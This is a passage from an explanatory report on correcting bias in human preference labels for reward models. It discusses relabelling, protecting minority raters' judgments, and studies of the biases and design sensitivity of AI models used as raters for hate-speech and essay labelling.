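Reweighting the labels to correct a bias requires the developer to know which bias is present and how strong it is. In an example from the section on pay, 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter response, but carelessness makes the longer one win 58% of the time. If each choice of the longer response counts half as much as a choice of the shorter one, the longer response's share falls to 41%, close to the correct 40%. If it counts 80% as much, the longer response still wins, with 52%. The developer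 can't determine the right weight from the labels alone, and any weight below 1 also discounts choices by careful raters who preferred the longer response for good reasons.

Relabelling avoids this guesswork if the new raters work under better conditions. If they have the same screen and time limit, they will probably repeat the bias. Close comparisons may be the most useful to relabel, because Wu found that errors on them did the most damage to reward models.

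The developer should choose pairs for relabelling without looking at which response won, because correcting only the results that look suspicious can create a new bias. Suppose the longer response is better in 50 of 100 pairs, and raters make ten random mistakes in each direction, so they also choose it 50 times. If the developer relabels only the 50 pairs that the longer response won, and gets every one right, ten labels will switch to the shorter response. The longer response will then win only 40 times, because the ten mistakes in favour of the shorter response haven't been corrected.

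The new labels may also contain errors, even if experts provide them. Hardy's *All that Glitters* studied ratings of classroom teaching and found that, when human labels are poor, standard measures can hide problems with both the labels and the models tested against them.

### Can corrections erase minority judgments?

Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to a religious group and flag jokes about it that the other 80 accept. The Dawid-Skene method would treat their flags as false alarms, and a filter based on agreement might remove these raters. A severity correction could treat them as strict in general and adjust all their labels, even on subjects where they judge like everyone else.

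The best reply to this objection is that a developer can correct for drift without bringing raters closer to the majority, by comparing each rater's labels with that rater's earlier ones and removing only the change. Someone who flagged the jokes in January and flags them again in June has not drifted, so the correction would leave their labels unchanged.

Developers can also keep more than one standard. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups raters by their perspectives on racism and gives each text a separate score for each group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual raters' views could do better on subjective tasks than models of the majority vote. Chew and colleagues propose checking whether a task's labels look more like judgments of one shared truth or of several individual truths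 before deciding whether to combine them.

Raj's results suggest that some corrections represent unusual raters better. The corrected rewards were better at predicting choices between responses, and most of the improvement came from a minority of raters with unusual offsets. He also found that demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to raters' offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

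A difference between a rater's earlier and current labels for the anchor items can be an improvement. If a rater learns that a phrase is a slur and starts to flag it, subtracting the change would undo that improvement. A correction is easier to justify when an experiment has linked the shift to a working condition. Developers should keep the original labels so that they can reverse a mistaken correction.

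### Replacing people with AI raters

AI raters don't get tired or worry about pay, and they won't remember the anchors if each request starts fresh. But they have their own biases, which different models can share.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine AI models with people who had labelled social media comments for hate speech. Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers took 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, kept the human estimates of how hateful they were, and used a Rasch model to estimate how readily each AI model flagged hateful features.

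All nine models flagged them more readily than the median human rater did, so averaging the nine would not remove the difference. The difference also doesn't show whether the models or the human raters were right, because the scale came from human judgments.

The models had other biases too:

- When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, most models became less likely to choose the more hateful answer. The change was statistically significant for four models, and for one of them the odds fell by nearly half.
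- On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models were readier to see hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their general tendency would predict. Most were less ready to see it in comments about gay people.
- Agreement between models on the question about violence was fairly high (alpha of 0.76), although they did not use the five possible answers in a consistent order of severity.

People wrote the comments, so the results don't measure how these models rate AI outputs. AI raters also aren't consistently stricter or more lenient than people. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of essay scoring, found that a language model was about as severe as a human expert, while most of the models in Sunkavalli's study scored essays lower than people did.

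In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI raters' labels depend on the design of the task. Seven models labelled the 3,000 tweets from the five-version experiment described in the section on interfaces. The researchers varied whether the models judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether they saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether they had to state their confidence. Each model labelled the tweets three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

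Models usually repeated their labels when the design stayed the same, with a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 when the design changed. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

The form's design affected AI raters more than people. Its effect on the share of labels varied 1.4 times as much for AI raters as for people with offensive language, and 1.9 times as much with hate speech, although the two groups did not use identical designs. Asking about both categories together had opposite effects, lowering the share of tweets labeled offensive by 6.0 percentage points for people but raising it by 2.7 points for the models. A developer therefore can't assume that a form tested on people will affect an AI rater in the same way.

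The models' stated confidence did not solve the problem. It matched agreement with their own labels better than agreement with people's labels, and asking for it raised the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

AI raters can drift when a provider updates the model, as Sunkavalli's five version changes showed. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed copy of an open model. Such a copy could also help detect drift in people. Suppose it gives model A's outputs an average of 4.1 and model B's 4.3, while people give A's outputs 3.8 in week 1 and B's 3.6 in week 4. The gap between people and the AI rater has grown by 0.4 points, which suggests that the people became stricter. But the same result would appear if the AI rater were biased toward B's style.

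People still need to check AI raters. Reiter and colleagues cite a method by Merlo and colleagues (2025) that estimates the errors in an AI model's labels of whether search results are relevant. It required people to review a random 6–16% of the labels. If these reviewers are hurried, the method will count some of the AI rater's correct labels as errors and miss errors that the reviewers make too.
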